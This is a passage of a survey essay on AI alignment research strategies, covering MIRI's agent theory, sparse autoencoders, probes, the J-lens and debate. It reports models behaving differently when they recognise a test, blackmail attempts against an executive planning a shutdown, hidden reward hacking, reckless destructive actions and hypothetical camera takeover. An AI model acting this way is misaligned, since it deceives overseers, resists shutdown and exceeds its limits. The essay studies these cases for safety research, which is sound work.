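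Taylor assumed that the first AI systems powerful enough to decide the world's future would be good at planning, meaning they would choose actions by predicting long-term consequences. She argued that if AI develops in the usual way, this planning will happen in subsystems, because researchers have no theory of good reasoning to put at the top level. The subsystems' goals would then be in some sense random, and a very powerful system with a random goal would probably be catastrophic. MIRI hoped to find a simple core of good reasoning and get people to build AI around it. The research summary in MIRI's *Aligning advanced AI with human interests* therefore prioritizes precisely specified decision algorithms over methods like genetic algorithms, which evolve programs through selection.

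Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who had discussed the argument with Taylor, doubted the premise most. AlphaGo predicts the consequences of moves but has no model of the physical world, and he thought the first decisive systems might also plan only within certain domains. He also suspected that training would push a subsystem's goal towards something reasonable. Taylor replied that selection constrains goals very little, because agents with quite different final goals can behave alike during selection.

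People who accepted the argument had other alternatives to joining MIRI's programme. They could use limited AI systems as tools and do the planning themselves, or learn to align a system whose planning happens in an opaque subsystem. Taylor identified the second approach as the main part of Paul Christiano's research. She also conceded that MIRI's focus on problems such as decision theory rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for explicitly.

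Taylor was right that the reasoning would happen inside the trained network, as nearly everything people would call reasoning does in today's leading systems. But MIRI's own remedy would be hardest to apply in that case.

### Dewey's assessment

In 2017, Daniel Dewey assessed the programme for Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker where he led the work on technical AI safety. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down the case for it. The version he found most convincing was that people who don't understand how an AI system should reason will make many design mistakes, and even a small mistake could be disastrous if the system is powerful enough. He agreed that existing theories were inadequate and that basic science had an excellent record elsewhere.

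He thought MIRI's theories had roughly a 25% chance of applying to the first advanced AI systems. He knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. The nearest examples were Solomonoff induction and AIXI, a theory of an ideal agent based on Solomonoff induction. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered that a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI was claiming. Practical approximations might also lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. The theories were even less likely to apply if advanced AI came soon, because it would then probably resemble the machine learning of 2017.

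Few AI researchers supported the work, which lowered Dewey's estimate further. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own advisers about five of MIRI's papers, and most saw little potential in them for reducing risk. Dewey took this seriously, but he thought the lack of supporters might reflect MIRI's distance from universities. Professional philosophers had also mostly ignored MIRI's decision theory, which he was fairly sure was good philosophy.

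He eventually estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help if people did little other alignment research. He lowered this to 10% after accounting for the alternatives. The main one was to train AI systems directly on human reasoning and feedback, so that a very harmful decision could only result from a series of steps that people endorsed.

Soares replied that AIXI was a poor test because it combined ideas the field was already using. He thought the basic theories of Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better precedents, because people could use them to judge which tools fitted a problem and whether they were making progress. He compared the mistakes he feared to an early-1970s decision about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes. He didn't expect most serious design flaws to end in catastrophe.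 More often, he thought, the system wouldn't work, or its developers would see that it was misaligned but be unable to fix it in time.

Since then, developers have relied heavily on training with human feedback, as Dewey expected. The case for its safety looks weaker than it did in 2017. Barnes and Christiano's obfuscated arguments are a problem for any method that depends on people approving steps one at a time. Dewey had said that serious trouble with the alternative would make him more optimistic about MIRI's approach. But such trouble would only increase the need for a theory of reasoning. It wouldn't make MIRI's theory any easier to apply to a trained network, which was his larger doubt.

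Even at a 10% chance, Dewey wanted some of the work to continue, because hardly anyone else would fund it and it could turn out to matter more than he thought. He judged MIRI's size at the time about right for finding out whether it did, and was ambivalent about funding its growth.

### Wentworth's case for materials science

*The Plan* (Wentworth, 2021) makes a newer case for foundations first. Getting from medieval castles to skyscrapers took advances in materials and structural engineering, and most of the experiments behind those advances were on metals, beams and columns, not on slightly taller stone towers. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, argues that repeatedly testing and revising alignment methods is like building the taller towers, because nobody understands alignment well enough to tell whether a new version is an improvement.

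His plan includes engineering. He wanted to build what he called a thermometer for abstractions, a tool that could reliably find concepts such as "tree" inside a trained network and present them in a standard form. The tool would test the theory, and it would be useful even if the rest of the plan failed. This improves on MIRI's position, since a logical inductor had no near-term use that could show whether the research was on course.

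Wentworth thought MIRI had been asking slightly the wrong questions. Its work on "tiling agents", which make copies of themselves, was about formal proof systems that prove things about their successors. He would have treated this problem as a first model of evolution, which researchers could check against real organisms. He wanted a theory that covered bacteria, cats, markets and neural networks, partly because there is plenty of data on all of them. In his view, MIRI had focused too narrowly on one kind of machine, with provable guarantees, that it hoped somebody would build. A top-down picture had influenced the choice of components but was not detailed enough to show whether they would be useful.

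In 2021 he gave the plan a better than even chance of working in time. He thought advanced AI was probably 10 to 15 years away, and he expected the field to have the right basic questions and tools within about five years. That period ends in December 2026, and researchers still have no agreed instrument of the kind he described. He also wrote that he would change strategy substantially only if 18 to 24 months remained, which he thought was long enough to build something from what people understood by then.

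### MIRI turns to policy

MIRI had started to hedge before Dewey's assessment appeared. In July 2016 it announced a second agenda, on machine learning, to pursue alongside the first. According to its end-of-year update (MIRI, 2024), it reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022 and scaled back its ambitions for alignment research. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the change.

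In January 2024, MIRI (2024) judged it very unlikely that alignment research would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It expected to prioritize its policy and communications work over research from then on. By December, MIRI considered a catastrophe extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research, although it still supported some alignment work.

Wentworth published an update to his plan every December from 2022 to 2024. Much of the other abstract mathematics in AI safety now starts from someone's plan. In 2025 and 2026, ARIA's theory teams worked on languages originally needed for its gatekeeper, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved theorems about debate that fill a known gap in a safety case. These researchers can say what their results are for, though the results may also go unused.

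### Why people have used the theory so little

The simplest explanation is that MIRI built the wrong components. A theory of ideal reasoning helps only if people can relate it to the systems they have, and nobody has shown how to use logical induction to predict or correct the behaviour of a large trained network. In 2017, Dewey suggested the fair test of trying to apply such theories to existing AI systems. A clear success would count strongly against this explanation. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika have since criticized abstract safety research more generally.

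MIRI's own statements suggest that the programme lacked time. Garrabrant and colleagues called logical induction a first step, and a decade is short for basic mathematics. But MIRI was describing the whole alignment field, so its pessimism is weak evidence about this programme in particular, and anyone can call an unused component unfinished. The programme also had a deadline that seL4 didn't, since a verified kernel can sit unused for years until somebody needs it. MIRI wanted its theory to influence how people built advanced AI, so the theory had to be ready before developers committed to another method. They committed to large neural networks, and more years of work on the same problems would not by themselves have made the results fit those networks.

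The work may also have helped people think more clearly, though this is hard to measure. Taylor's distinction is a plausible example, since it describes today's language models well and needs no theorem. Some defenders consider this clarity the programme's main purpose and don't expect equations that describe a real system. One critic replies that people are unlikely to learn much about aligning real systems from a theory loose enough to cover them. A funder could check by asking people who train or test AI models whether any of these concepts has changed a decision they made. Even if one has, they might have been able to get the concept without the mathematics.

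For the use MIRI originally intended, the evidence favours the first explanation, at least while advanced AI consists of trained networks. That doesn't make the theorems wrong or the original bet unreasonable. Dewey gave the bet a one in ten chance of success and still thought it worth funding.

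## Interpretability, the study of the parts of trained networks

Interpretability researchers start with the trained network itself, whereas MIRI's researchers built a theory that they couldn't apply to trained networks. Interpretability researchers can run a network on any text, record every intermediate number, change some of those numbers and see how the output changes. For most of the field's history they have worked bottom-up, because they expected that understanding a model's internals would be useful later, such as for detecting when it lies.

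### Features and circuits

The most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer a network, as a programmer might work out what a program does from its machine code. Researchers look for features, the things a network represents, such as a wheel or the French language, and then trace how earlier features combine into later ones. A circuit is a connected group of features that does a recognizable job.

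Chris Olah and colleagues described a circuit of this kind in an image classifier in 2020. A neuron that responds to cars takes its input from neurons that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels, and the connections favour windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. These connections explain why the neuron responds to cars, and suggest that an upside-down car would excite it less. If a whole network consisted of circuits like this, people could hope to understand it piece by piece.

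But another neuron in the same classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Networks seem to represent far more concepts than they have neurons. Each concept is represented by a direction, which is a pattern of activity across many neurons, and these patterns overlap. This overlap, called superposition, works because only a few concepts matter for any one image or piece of text, but it prevents people from finding the concepts by looking at neurons one at a time.

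### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network meant to separate the overlapping patterns. For each word or piece of a word, a layer of the model produces a list of numbers called an activation. The SAE converts this into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and is trained to rebuild the activation from the few nonzero entries. Each entry represents a candidate feature with its own direction, and its value is the feature's strength. Google DeepMind has trained SAEs with about 131,000 features for a layer of its Gemma 2 9B model, where an activation has only 3,584 numbers.

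Training adjusts the SAE to make this quantity small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

Here x is the activation and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction, which is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of x and x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ is the amount it adds for each additional active feature.

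Suppose a tiny model has two neurons and represents three concepts: dogs in the direction (1, 0), Paris in the direction (0, 1), and chess in the direction (0.6, 0.8). If λ is 0.1, the SAE could account for two slightly different activations in these ways:

| Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error | Active features | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 3 × dogs + 4 × Paris | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
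| (3, 4) | 5 × chess | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| (3.2, 4) | 5 × chess + 0.2 × dogs | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| (3.2, 4) | 5.12 × chess | 0.0256 | 1 | 0.1256 |

The first activation could be explained as a lot of dogs and a lot of Paris, but the penalty favours the simpler explanation, chess. The second comes from a text about chess that briefly mentions a dog. The correct explanation has no error, but including the dog increases the penalty by more than it reduces the error, so the SAE leaves the dog out.

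In a real SAE, training also has to find the directions from an enormous number of activations, and nobody labels the directions "dogs" or "chess" in advance. People, or more often another AI model, look at the texts that activate a feature and guess what it represents. Many SAEs penalize the sum of the feature strengths instead of the number of active features. This makes training easier, but it also makes every feature look slightly weaker than it is.

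### Measuring a part without a use for it

Researchers had no list of a model's true features to compare with the SAE's, so they mostly judged SAEs by how small their error was for a given number of active features. But a good score doesn't guarantee useful features. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that the penalty depends only on how often features are active on average. Two features that are each active on 10% of words receive the same penalty as one active on 19% and another on 1%. Training therefore produced some features that were active very often, and people frequently couldn't make sense of them.

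The usual test of whether people could understand the features had a similar weakness, since it weighted every feature equally. An SAE could score very well if nearly all its features represented particular pairs of words, which are easy to describe, even if a few incomprehensible features carried all the information. Smith and colleagues recommend also weighting each feature by how often it is active, which reveals this problem.

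### SAEs against a simpler tool

In 2025, Smith and colleagues applied SAEs to a task that matters outside interpretability research, detecting harmful requests, including those that contain a jailbreak (text meant to trick a model into helping).

They compared SAEs with linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the prompt as harmful if the total is high enough. It learns the weights from labelled examples. The researchers expected a probe to do very well on prompts like those in its training data, but thought an SAE might do better on unfamiliar ones, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features would have less opportunity to pick up accidental details of its training examples.

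They used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 similar prompts for validation, and 3,850 prompts from different sources for the harder test. The training prompts contained four jailbreaks and the harder test contained two others. Some prompts included a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as a count of the words in that request, so a classifier couldn't succeed just by spotting alarming language.

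The linear probe scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A score of 1 means it ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best single SAE feature couldn't separate even the training examples well. A classifier using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

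Another experiment helps explain the result. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had discarded information the probe needed, as it discarded the dog in the example above.

SAEs did help the team find a mistake in their data. One of the best features for separating the two sets of training prompts was a feature for question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. Correcting such differences also kept the linear probes from learning them, so the comparison was a little unfair to SAEs. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could detect such problems about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe a discouraging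 pattern in which SAEs looked promising at first, but the advantage disappeared after a serious search for a good alternative.

SAE features may still be meaningful despite these results. The model may not treat harmful intent as a single concept, and Smith and colleagues became unsure whether even a perfect SAE should have outperformed the alternatives. But several other groups had also reported disappointing results, on tasks such as making a model forget something. Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should be easier to find tasks where they beat the alternatives. The team stopped prioritizing SAE research but kept the existing SAEs for exploratory work.

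### Choosing problems by their use

In December 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads that Google DeepMind team, and his colleagues drew a broader conclusion in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and thought they would have learned faster by testing them on practical tasks. They now wanted researchers to choose a goal that would help advanced AI go well, find a task on current models that measures progress towards it, and try the simplest methods first. They still supported open-ended exploration, but recommended limiting it to a fixed period, such as two weeks, and then testing what it found.

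Their main example is a problem Anthropic had with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations that represented being tested, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction that worked best came from comparing the activations for just two contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The researchers understood the model very incompletely, but well enough to repair the test.

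In this approach, researchers ask what a component is for before building it, which is the most useful habit of top-down work, but they don't need a complete design. The chosen task must resemble the real problem, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that it may not. For example, a lie detector could work perfectly on models that write "I should lie now" and fail on any model that doesn't write down its intention to lie.

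*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a blog post from 2026, argues that competition with methods that ignore a model's internals will also distort interpretability research. Studying the internals takes extra work, so only projects that improve a measurable result will survive, whether or not they help anyone understand the model better. This is a reasonable worry about what gets funded, but it doesn't give a developer a reason to use the worse of two tools.

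### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, answered within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He still wants to understand networks fully, for two reasons. First, some questions are very hard to settle from outside, such as whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' goals. He compares studying a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values, which gives a sketchy and often misleading picture, and understanding it fully to using a proper debugger. Second, people who know why a safety method works can better guess whether it will keep working on future models.

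Gao agrees that research needs tests, but he wants tests of understanding. For example, a researcher could explain when each feature is active, replace the feature's real values with values predicted from the explanation, and check whether the model performs as well as before. The researcher could also remove everything outside a supposed circuit and check whether the behaviour remains. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far. Gao thinks this leaves plenty of room to measure progress, although it also shows how far away full understanding is.

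Gao thinks there has been progress. In 2022, researchers traced how a small language model finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, components that move information between words, with 64 channels each. OpenAI's newer circuits explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the OpenAI team trained new models specifically to have simple circuits, so they haven't yet shown that they can simplify the circuits in an ordinary model. Gao's next target is a fully understandable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018.

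One commenter doubted that full understanding is possible even in principle. A model contains a great deal of detail about the world, and to be certain about one part of it, a person would have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere changes the answer. Also, when a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts may compensate, and the experiment then gives a misleading picture of what the disabled part did. The commenter still wanted the work to continue because it could produce tools that nobody would find otherwise.

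Nanda and Gao disagree less than their titles suggest. Nanda and colleagues call full reverse-engineering one bet among several and want to judge it by its results on tasks. That seems right for most researchers on the evidence of 2025, since researchers had used partial understanding to repair a real test but had fully explained only very simple behaviour. But those tasks involved models that did little to hide anything, and another commenter on Gao's post expected the simple methods to stop working once developers relied on them heavily. If so, full reverse-engineering will matter much more later than it does now.

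Both approaches assume that what people learn about today's models will apply to more advanced ones. *Thoughts on AGI safety from the top* calls this a microscopic assumption and notes that it is harder to defend the more specific the work is. A general method for finding features might still be useful after a change of architecture, but a detailed map of the features in Gemma 2 9B almost certainly won't be. A researcher worried about unneeded components should therefore put more effort into the method than the map.

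### "Top-down" transparency

In their 2023 paper *Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency*, Andy Zou and colleagues start with a concept such as honesty. They give a model many pairs of prompts that differ in that concept, for instance one telling it to answer truthfully and one telling it to answer untruthfully, and look for the direction in its activations that best accounts for the difference. They can then measure how far a new activation points in that direction, or add the direction to the activations to make the model more honest. They can do this without knowing which neurons or circuits produce the direction.

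Zou and colleagues use "top-down" to describe the level at which they study the network. They take the term from cognitive science, where top-down researchers study patterns across the whole brain and bottom-up researchers study individual neurons and the connections between them. In the strategic sense, representation engineering is usually bottom-up. For example, a team might build an honesty meter because it will probably be useful, without having a design for a safe system that would include it. A team could also work top-down in the strategic sense by tracing circuits, a method that Zou and colleagues call bottom-up. It would begin with a design for a safe system, notice that the design needs a way to find deliberate sabotage in one particular computation, and trace circuits to provide it.

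Subtracting a direction, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, belongs to the same family of methods, as do linear probes. These methods have been the most useful so far when people already know which concept they are looking for, but a model's developers may not know what to worry about. SAEs don't require anyone to choose a concept in advance, so researchers who no longer expect them to be the best at detection still use them to look for things they didn't anticipate.

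### Words the model hasn't said

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which Anthropic published in July, describes a newer tool for finding surprises, called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to output, either immediately or later. The researchers calculate how a tiny change to the activation at a given layer would affect the model's final layer at that position and every later one. They average this over 1,000 prompts so that the result reflects the model's general behavior rather than one particular context. The averages form one matrix per layer. Multiplying an activation by its layer's matrix, and then applying the model's usual last step for choosing words, gives a readable, ranked list of words.

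The list often contains words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of asking a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appears on the list at intermediate layers, although the model writes only "8". When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the model answered "6", so the list reflects something the model uses in its reasoning. When they removed the strongest of these directions throughout a text, the model still wrote fluently but nearly lost its ability to reason in several steps.

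Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens on safety tests, including one in which Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, its lists included "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for words like "fake" and "fictional". The share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

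This is good evidence that recognizing a test was one reason for the model's good behaviour. It wasn't the only reason, since the model still refused in 93% of the altered runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. The exact rate is less reliable than the direction of the change. Nanda expects errors in the J-lens to matter more when people use it to alter a model than when they only read the list, because removing a direction takes away only part of a concept and also disturbs other things.

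The lens also picked up goals that other researchers had deliberately trained into models. One model had learned to exploit the biases of the systems that score its answers and to hide this. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words for this model even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", and they never appeared for a comparison model without the hidden goal. But the researchers knew the goal and counted the words that matched it. An auditor who didn't know the goal would have to notice these two words among many ordinary ones and guess that they mattered.

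In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Nanda reports that he reproduced the original paper's main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another developer, and wants to try the lens when auditing Google's own models. He expects it to suggest possible explanations for odd behaviour, but also to miss important things and raise false alarms. He wouldn't be surprised if it didn't help in a particular investigation, but adds that hardly any existing interpretability method does better.

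Some of the lens's limitations are already known. It can name only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also lists concepts without showing how they relate, so an auditor who saw "user", "deceive" and "attacker" couldn't tell from the list who was deceiving whom. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a model might carry out a well-practised harmful behaviour automatically, without using the representations the lens reads.

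### Interpretability in published safety assessments

Developers have begun to include this kind of evidence in system cards, the reports they publish on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had experimented with SAE features, attribution graphs (diagrams of how features lead to an answer) and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) when assessing Claude Opus 4.6. According to the online digest *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic used an SAE for the later Claude Mythos Preview, including features it labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

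Interpretability results have added to what Anthropic could learn from behaviour alone. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. The company's analysis of the model's internals indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressions while carrying them out. This affects the choice of remedy, because teaching a model that an action is wrong won't help much if it already represents the action as wrong.

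In these examples, interpretability helped explain or uncover bad behaviour. It is much harder to use interpretability as evidence that a model has no hidden bad behaviour left.

### How good the tools would have to be

Interpretability is most needed to support the argument that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well in use. Tests alone can't establish this if the model can recognize them. A developer could partly address this problem by removing the model's awareness of being tested and repeating the tests. Buhl and colleagues' safety case for debate has a similar gap, because a model might deliberately withhold its best arguments during training.

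For that purpose, the tool has to remove nearly all of the awareness without causing bad behaviour itself. The developer also needs many more runs than 180. Even if the altered runs were all independent and Sonnet 4.5 hadn't attempted blackmail in any of them, the true rate could still have been as high as 1 in 60, which is far too high for a model that handles millions of conversations.

Monitoring a model in use requires a different kind of accuracy. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A probe that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will catch 99 harmful requests and raise 9,999 false alarms. A probe that scores 0.999 on Smith and colleagues' scale could behave like this. It would still be very useful as a first filter, because the developer could run a slower and more expensive check on about 10,000 requests instead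 of a million. A safety argument would then depend on how the two checks perform together, including whether they tend to miss the same requests.

The hardest claim to support is that a model has no dangerous plan. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda suggested that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help people get by, as long as they had other methods to fill the gaps. Suppose a plan depends on one concept. An auditor who checks on three separate occasions will miss that concept only once in 1,000 times if it is among the 90% the tool can detect, but will always miss it if it is among the other 10%. Repeated checks therefore can't bring the overall chance of a miss below 10%, and that chance is higher if dangerous concepts are harder to detect than ordinary ones. To rule out a hidden plan, people would need something much closer to Gao's full understanding,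 or a reason to believe that any workable plan must involve concepts the tool can detect.

Developers can also ruin a good tool by training against it. If they penalize a model whenever a probe detects deception, the model may stop deceiving people, or it may learn to deceive them in a way the probe can't detect. Less direct training could cause a milder version of the problem. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Without interruption, its average dishonesty score on a test about made-up software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words like "ethical" and "honestly" became more common in its J-lens lists. Removing the directions for such words raised the score to 0.22, so the words reflected a real change in this case. But an auditor who sees "honestly" on a model's list has to know how the developer trained the model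 before treating the word as a good sign.

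## What the cases show about when each strategy works

Each of the five programmes depended on an assumption that could have been false, and people tested these assumptions at very different times.

| Programme | Main assumption | When and how people tested it | What failed | What remained usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (top-down) | An honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument. | By December 2020, with people playing the AI systems | Sometimes neither side could find the flaw. | The basic game, and a list of problems that people can work on separately |
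| Safeguarded AI (top-down at first) | ARIA had to pay for the machine-learning component, and developers would agree to use gatekeepers. | In 2025 and 2026, by watching AI progress and politics | Much of the component seemed likely to arrive anyway, and an agreement became less likely. | Work on modelling languages and on software for checking proofs |
| seL4 (bottom-up) | Many systems would need a kernel that reliably keeps programs apart. | By 2017, with professional attackers on a drone and a helicopter | Nothing in the verified isolation, though the proofs leave out timing | The kernel, its proof and the proof tools |
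| Agent theory (bottom-up) | Designers of advanced AI could use a theory of ideal reasoning. | Nobody ran an agreed test, and developers chose large trained networks. | Nobody has shown how to apply the theory to those networks. | The theorems, and perhaps some clearer concepts |
| Sparse autoencoders (bottom-up) | Separating a network's features would help with practical tasks. | In 2025, against a simpler tool for detecting harmful requests | The simpler tool did better. | The trained SAEs, for exploring what a network represents |

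Researchers can find out early that an approach is failing if they have a test that could end the project. A complete design is one way to find such a test, but not the only one. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had no design for a safe AI system, but it learned within a year or so that SAEs weren't much help, because it tried them on a practical task and compared them with a tool that needed less compute. The agent theorists also work bottom-up, and after more than ten years nobody has agreed on a test of their work. ARIA had a detailed plan, but no experiment could have shown whether governments would agree to gatekeepers.

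Researchers who disagree about strategy usually frame the question as whether to start with existing AI systems and make them safer, or to start with what a finished system would have to be like.

### The case for starting from present systems

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, want researchers to make AI systems steadily safer as the technology develops. They contrast this with trying to "swerve towards safety at the end" by working out, in the abstract, a mechanism that would make a very advanced system completely safe.

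Their main reason is that many plausible ideas in machine learning don't work, so researchers need quick feedback to discard the bad ones. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend studying "microcosms", problems in today's systems that share important features with a feared future problem. For example, a model with a trojan behaves normally until it meets a secret trigger, and then misbehaves. Researchers can plant a trojan and check whether a detection tool finds it, but nobody can yet study a far more advanced system that is waiting for a chance to turn on its developers. They also warn that adding too many futuristic constraints to a microcosm can make it too hard to study.

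Hendrycks and Mazeika also argue that abstract work encourages developers to add safety late, although a 1984 report on military aircraft estimated that engineers make about 75% of safety-critical decisions early in a system's development. They say that such work gives policymakers nothing to use in a crisis, and that it aims for zero risk, whereas engineers count "nines" of reliability. A system that works 99% of the time has two nines, and each extra nine means a tenth as many failures. They suspect that abstract safety research is as poorly suited to its problem as an old attempt to design image recognition from applied mathematics, which researchers abandoned decades ago.

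MIRI's experience supports them on that last point. But debate also began as abstract theory, and starting from a whole design didn't prevent quick feedback, because people could test it by playing the debaters themselves. The charge of demanding perfection doesn't fit Safeguarded AI either, because a 1 in 10,000 limit on harm is four nines of reliability. Hendrycks and Mazeika's argument against research that nobody can test is a good one, but it counts most heavily against MIRI, whose work was bottom-up, so it isn't a reason to avoid starting from a design.

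In *How I select alignment research projects*, Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, gives more practical advice. He sometimes starts from a problem and sometimes from a technique that seems to be working, whose use he may work out only later. For instance, he knew that people cared whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them. He tried some questions on a model and got an interesting result, which showed him how to make progress. After about a day of experiments like this, he writes up the results and asks colleagues whether to continue. If the idea turns out not to matter, he has sometimes lost only a couple of hours.

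Perez thinks bottom-up work is especially effective just after a more capable generation of models appears, when plenty of easy work is still undone. He leans towards starting from the problem when developers must solve it before they can safely build larger models, as with jailbreaks. He also thinks pure bottom-up work suits junior researchers less well unless a mentor can tell them whether their direction makes sense. Experiments don't help much when the hard part is deciding what would be worth showing. His colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week thinking about which kind of misbehaving model to build. That partly led to the "sleeper agents" project, in which safety training sometimes failed to remove a model's hidden behaviour.

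A critic called Perez's method a recipe for projects that somebody else would have done anyway. Perez replied that this forward-chaining style is controversial among alignment researchers, and that people who don't like his research shouldn't follow his advice. He favours it partly because he thinks some fairly promising agendas have too few people working on them, and that someone who works fast could double the good work on one. He thinks anyone who finds the existing agendas unpromising should do something else.

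We can't settle that dispute from the five programmes, because nobody knows what other people would have done. But the programmes do show how much the advice depends on the work an experiment takes. Anthropic found its most effective direction for test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 by comparing two prompts, so a wrong guess would have wasted little work. The seL4 team put about 20 person-years into a proof, and a hunch wouldn't justify that much effort.

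### The case for starting from the whole

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the debate plan, described in 2021 how he tests a whole design before anyone builds it. He proposes a training method and then looks for a plausible, though not necessarily likely, story in which it produces an AI system that deceives people and resists correction. He changes or abandons the method if he finds such a story or if the method would make AI systems uncompetitive.

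In one of Christiano's examples, developers train a model to predict what a set of cameras will record after any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plan whose video it expects to be rated highest. This could fail if the system finds a plan to secretly take over the cameras and show people appealing fake footage, which they would rate higher than footage of anything it could really achieve. Christiano considered giving the raters AI assistants to point out what they had missed. But the model might know things that nobody can break down into steps for an assistant to check, such as what software is running on a computer out of view.

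The stories also have to survive criticism. In another story, the AI system predicts everything by simulating atoms. Christiano realized that a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes that computer, so he discarded that version, but a more complicated one had the same basic problem.

Thinking of one story in which a method fails is often quicker than measuring how trained models behave, and it doesn't require knowing what future AI will look like. Christiano gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which he couldn't think of such a story. He also thought there might be a 50% chance that theory would produce no big insights, so he wanted other people to run experiments at the same time.

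Debate is a fair test of this approach, which does quite well there because people had foreseen on paper the general problem behind obfuscated arguments before it appeared in the experiments. Arithmetic alone can reveal some flaws. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore used a scoring rule under which exaggerating lowers a debater's average score.

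However, a researcher can reject a plan only for failures that somebody has thought of. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) examines debaters who argue honestly and follow the rules but still disclose information through the transcript that they shouldn't. A protocol could solve the problem of obfuscated arguments and still allow this.

Looking for the worst case is a good way to find a plan's assumptions but a poor way to decide which research to fund. Christiano's standard, for example, would probably have ruled out Safeguarded AI at the start, because gatekeepers weren't competitive. Dalrymple guessed that even if the programme succeeded, people would expect restricted systems to earn only 6% of what unrestricted AI could earn. Applying the standard would have pointed to the plan's weakest assumption years before ARIA gave up on it. But rejecting the plan would also have meant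 losing the verification tools, which may be useful without any agreement.

Joe Carlsmith, who has written a series of essays on solving alignment, similarly wants people to improve the odds of success as much as they can with the effort available, rather than try to be safe however hard the problem turns out to be. People who focus too much on "provably safe" systems may neglect more ordinary methods that would help. But he doesn't think the hard cases can be ignored, and he is disturbed by how many approaches seem to have no plan for them.

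Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, starts from systems that have to work the first time. His example is a sensor package that colleagues at his former engineering firm built for the Parker Solar Probe, which nobody could test in the sun's outer atmosphere before launch. Engineers deal with this by building models that calculate the finished instrument's performance from the tolerances of its components. They then heat, shake and irradiate the hardware and compare many measurements with the models' predictions, because hardware can pass a test and still behave in a way that the models don't explain.

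Byrnes thinks advanced AI will need the same depth of understanding. Developers can run some tests safely, but they can't rehearse the first time AI systems are spreading around the world and have a real chance to take power permanently. He says he doesn't know what the equivalent models would be for an AI system's motives.

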